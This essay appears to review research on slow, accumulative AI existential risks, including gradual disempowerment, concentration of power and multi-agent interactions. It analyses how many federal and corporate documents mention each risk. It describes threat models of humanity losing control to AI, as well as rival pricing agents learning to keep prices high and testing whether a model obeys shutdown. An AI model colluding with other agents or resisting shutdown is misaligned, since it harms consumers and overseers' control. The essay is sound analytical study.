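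Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, made a more modest argument. A risk factor, in Toby Ord's sense, is something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or harder to respond to, without necessarily causing one itself. They suggested several ways in which existing AI could be a risk factor:

- Competition over AI could increase tension between nuclear powers, or lead developers to neglect safety.
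- Social media algorithms could spread false information that makes people refuse vaccines during a deadly pandemic.
- AI surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power indefinitely.

They drew these connections as a diagram and found that relations between states affected five of the six sources of existential risk they considered. But the number of arrows doesn't measure how strong each effect is, and they called such comparisons "speculative at best". Bucknall did this work as an intern at the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on existential risk.

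### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of a slow catastrophe. It argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people's work. If AI does that work, the second reason disappears.

Workers' pay accounts for about 60% of US GDP and consumer spending for about 70%. Companies make what people want because people can pay for it, and most people get their money by working. If AI becomes better and cheaper than people at almost everything, companies that keep human staff will lose business to those that don't. Wages will then fall, and companies will have less reason to make things for people.

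Governments depend on people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and carry out decisions. Kulveit and colleagues fear a future in which governments resemble "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can more easily ignore their citizens. Taxes on AI companies' profits could have the same effect. Governments could also use automated weapons against crowds that soldiers might refuse to fire on.

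Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that destroyed its followers died out with them. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology even if it harmed everyone who believed it.

Kulveit and colleagues object to the obvious remedy for lost wages, which is for the government to tax AI companies and give everyone an income. They argue that citizens would then depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them, which could leave citizens in a weak political position.

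Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people may be richer than they are today, but AI systems make most of the important decisions. In "absolute disempowerment", people can't even secure what they need to live, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Either could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked, so technical work on aligning individual systems wouldn't be enough. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing disempowerment.

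A closely related danger is that power becomes concentrated in a few people who control AI. A ruler who could replace workers and soldiers with AI would need few allies. This concentration could happen quickly, for example in a coup, so it isn't always a slow risk.

AI systems could also cause harm through their interactions, even if each one works as intended. Pricing programs from rival shops might learn to keep prices high, or one trading program's sales might lead others to sell until the market crashes. The EU's legal duties on systemic risk apply to the makers of individual models, who may have done nothing wrong in such a case. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) survey these dangers in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* but say that much more work is needed to identify exactly how they could arise.

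### From lost jobs to lost control

Suppose an insurance company replaces its call centre staff with AI. The table applies Kulveit and colleagues' argument to show how this present harm could be the start of a permanent loss.

| Step | Why it might happen | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI replaces some workers | Companies are already doing this | Very little, though the effect on total employment is still small |
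| 2. AI does most paid work, and wages become a small part of the economy | AI may learn new kinds of work faster than people can | Labour's share of US GDP has stayed near 60% through a century of automation |
| 3. Governments live mainly on taxes on AI profits | They would have few wages to tax | AI companies might avoid the taxes |
| 4. Governments stop responding to voters | Some oil states can afford to ignore their citizens | Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is |
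| 5. Nobody can reverse this | AI surveillance could stop protests before they start | Splits among the rulers or pressure from abroad could still bring them down |

Only the first step has happened. If each of the other four has a 50% chance of following from the one before, then

chance of a permanent loss = 0.5⁴ ≈ 6%

If each has an 80% chance, the combined probability is 41%, and if each has a 20% chance, it is 0.2%. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities. The calculation also covers only one of the ways the outcome could happen.

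*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar sequence that ends with people unable to afford necessities. It concludes that much of the risk would have to be managed after the AI is in use, by controlling how it enters society and making sure that people's needs are met. This work would fall to finance ministries and welfare offices as much as to AI laboratories.

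### Which risks documents mention

Researchers need a list of risks to measure how much attention the slow ones receive. The most widely used list comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines existing ones. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI risk repository*, divided the risks into seven broad domains and found that the average document covered 67% of these domains. This figure doesn't show how thoroughly documents cover each domain, because a document could count as covering the "socioeconomic and environmental" domain even if it mentioned only data centres' energy use and not concentration of power.

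The repository also has a more detailed list, now with 24 risks. According to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), the category for risks from interacting AI agents was added only in April 2025. Anyone who used an earlier version would have found no documents in that category, however many discussed the problem.

Hung and colleagues used the 24 risks to study 684 American federal documents. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the same list to study what the world's largest companies say in public. They collected 539 annual reports and other documents from the 100 largest companies and a random sample of 100 others. They used a language model to look for statements that acknowledged a risk, and people checked the results.

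| Risk | Federal documents that mention it | Federal documents with detailed measures | Share of the 100 largest companies that acknowledge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 73 | 15% |
| Unsafe competition to build AI | 251 | 41 | 0% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 | 4% |
| Discrimination | 87 | 37 | 41% |
| Loss of human agency | 64 | 16 | 4% |
| Loss of a shared reality | 41 | 12 | 0% |
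| AI misalignment | 38 | 10 | 2% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 36 | 7 | 3% |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 | 0% |
| Devaluation of human creativity | 16 | 0 | 25% |
| Interacting AI agents | 9 | 1 | 1% |

Concentration of power and interactions between AI agents are among the least covered risks in both studies. Only one federal document included detailed measures against concentration of power, and none of the 100 largest companies acknowledged the risk. But AI misalignment, which is central to most AI takeover scenarios, also got little attention, so these documents don't suggest that concern about a sudden takeover has reduced attention to slow risks.

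The company figures partly reflect what companies are willing to admit, and a business has little reason to announce that it may become too powerful. Several leading AI developers are also missing because they weren't listed on a stock exchange. Of the 13 general-purpose AI developers in the top 100, 11 acknowledged discrimination as a risk and only two acknowledged misalignment.

### How the categories change the answer

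None of the 24 categories is "gradual disempowerment", so a researcher has to decide which ones to combine. One reasonable choice is loss of agency, loss of a shared reality, inequality and unemployment, concentration of power, devaluation of creativity, and interacting agents. These six have a total of 187 mentions in the federal documents. The share of documents that cover slow or systemic risks is therefore between 9%, if the mentions overlap as much as possible, and 27%, if no document mentions more than one of the six.

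Unsafe competition is arguably a systemic risk too, because it arises from how companies and governments respond to each other. Including it raises the range to 37–64%. Counting only documents with detailed measures against one of the original six risks lowers the range to 2–5%. People could therefore cite the same study to claim either that almost no documents deal with slow risks or that most do.

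The counts also depend on the language model's judgement. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warned that the model tends to mark a risk as covered when a document merely uses the language of governance. For instance, it might count a bill about staying ahead of China as a warning about unsafe competition, even if the bill contains no such warning. The appendix to the federal study also swaps the definitions of fraud and weapons. If the model used those definitions, the counts for the two risks are swapped too.

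The forum post *Most AI governance doesn't govern* is a useful comparison because it used a different list, of 29 risks. The average grade was 0.64 out of 3, and economic and societal risks were almost entirely unaddressed.

The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* put two systemic risks, unsafe competition and concentration of power, among the five most severe. They gave unsafe competition a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if people carried on as usual. Even with practical precautions, they put the chance above 10% for concentration of power and for inequality and unemployment. Saeri and colleagues found no correlation between how severe the experts thought a risk was and how many companies acknowledged it.

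The experts' ratings are a rough guide because their scale put a permanent authoritarian regime in the same category as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, though many people would consider the regime far worse. Some of the same MIT researchers worked on the expert survey and both studies of documents, so the three don't independently support each other.

Because the federal study leaves out general laws, it probably understates what governments do about slow risks too. Competition law, unemployment insurance and the tax system are among the main tools for dealing with monopolies and lost wages, though they might not be enough if AI took over most work.

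### Hard to test and easy to stretch

One objection to slow scenarios is that they involve so many interacting causes that nobody could test them. Kasirzadeh replies that the world is that complicated, and suggests using computer simulations and monitoring for early signs of trouble. This reply is a good reason to do more research, but it isn't evidence that the scenarios are right.

Kulveit and colleagues propose some useful measurements, such as labour's share of GDP, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and how much popular entertainment people still create. If AI could do most jobs and labour's share stayed near 60% for decades, that would count heavily against their theory. But they also describe a model in which wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages over the next few years would be only weak evidence against the theory.

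*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both accounts, points out that they assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose influence. That progress might be interrupted. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, for example, the blackouts would presumably also shut down many data centres and chip factories.

Another objection is that "existential" could come to mean any serious problem. Civilisations have collapsed before, and humanity survived. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is much more interconnected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that quickly became global. But societies recovered from the pandemic, so it is weak evidence that a future collapse would be permanent.

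The term "risk factor" can be applied even more loosely. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen include the carbon emissions from training AI models because those emissions contribute to climate change. By that standard, airlines and cement factories are existential risk factors too. The label is useful only if somebody estimates how much a factor adds to the risk.

However, slow risks shouldn't be excluded just because they are slow. If humanity permanently lost control of its future over 50 years, the result would be as bad as losing it in an afternoon. A loss is existential if people can't recover from it, and the argument that they couldn't is the least developed part of the slow scenarios. Relative disempowerment raises a further doubt, because some people might be content to live comfortably in a world that AI systems run.

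### A bridge or a third claimant

Kasirzadeh argues that the accumulative view can reconcile people who worry about extinction with people who worry about present harms. It does give them some common ground, because someone who fears a permanent dictatorship has a reason to care about police use of facial recognition today. Independent checks on such systems could prevent wrongful arrests now and make repression harder later.

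But Kasirzadeh acknowledges that some social risks have no existential implications. A biased loan program may hurt thousands of people without bringing society closer to collapse. A foundation that chose projects by how much they might reduce existential risk would probably fund work on surveillance and disinformation first, and researchers who study biased lending would have the same complaint as before.

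Work on slow risks also needs money and staff of its own. Kasirzadeh wants research on how social harms build up to get as much attention as research on how superintelligence could fail, and proposes both central oversight of advanced AI and a network of bodies to monitor different parts of society. Kulveit and colleagues think solutions will probably have to draw on economics, political science, sociology, anthropology and other fields. A funder who agreed with them all but had only one grant left would still have to choose between an economist who studies how states would behave without taxpayers, an engineer who tests whether a model will obey a shutdown command, and an auditor who checks a hiring program for bias.
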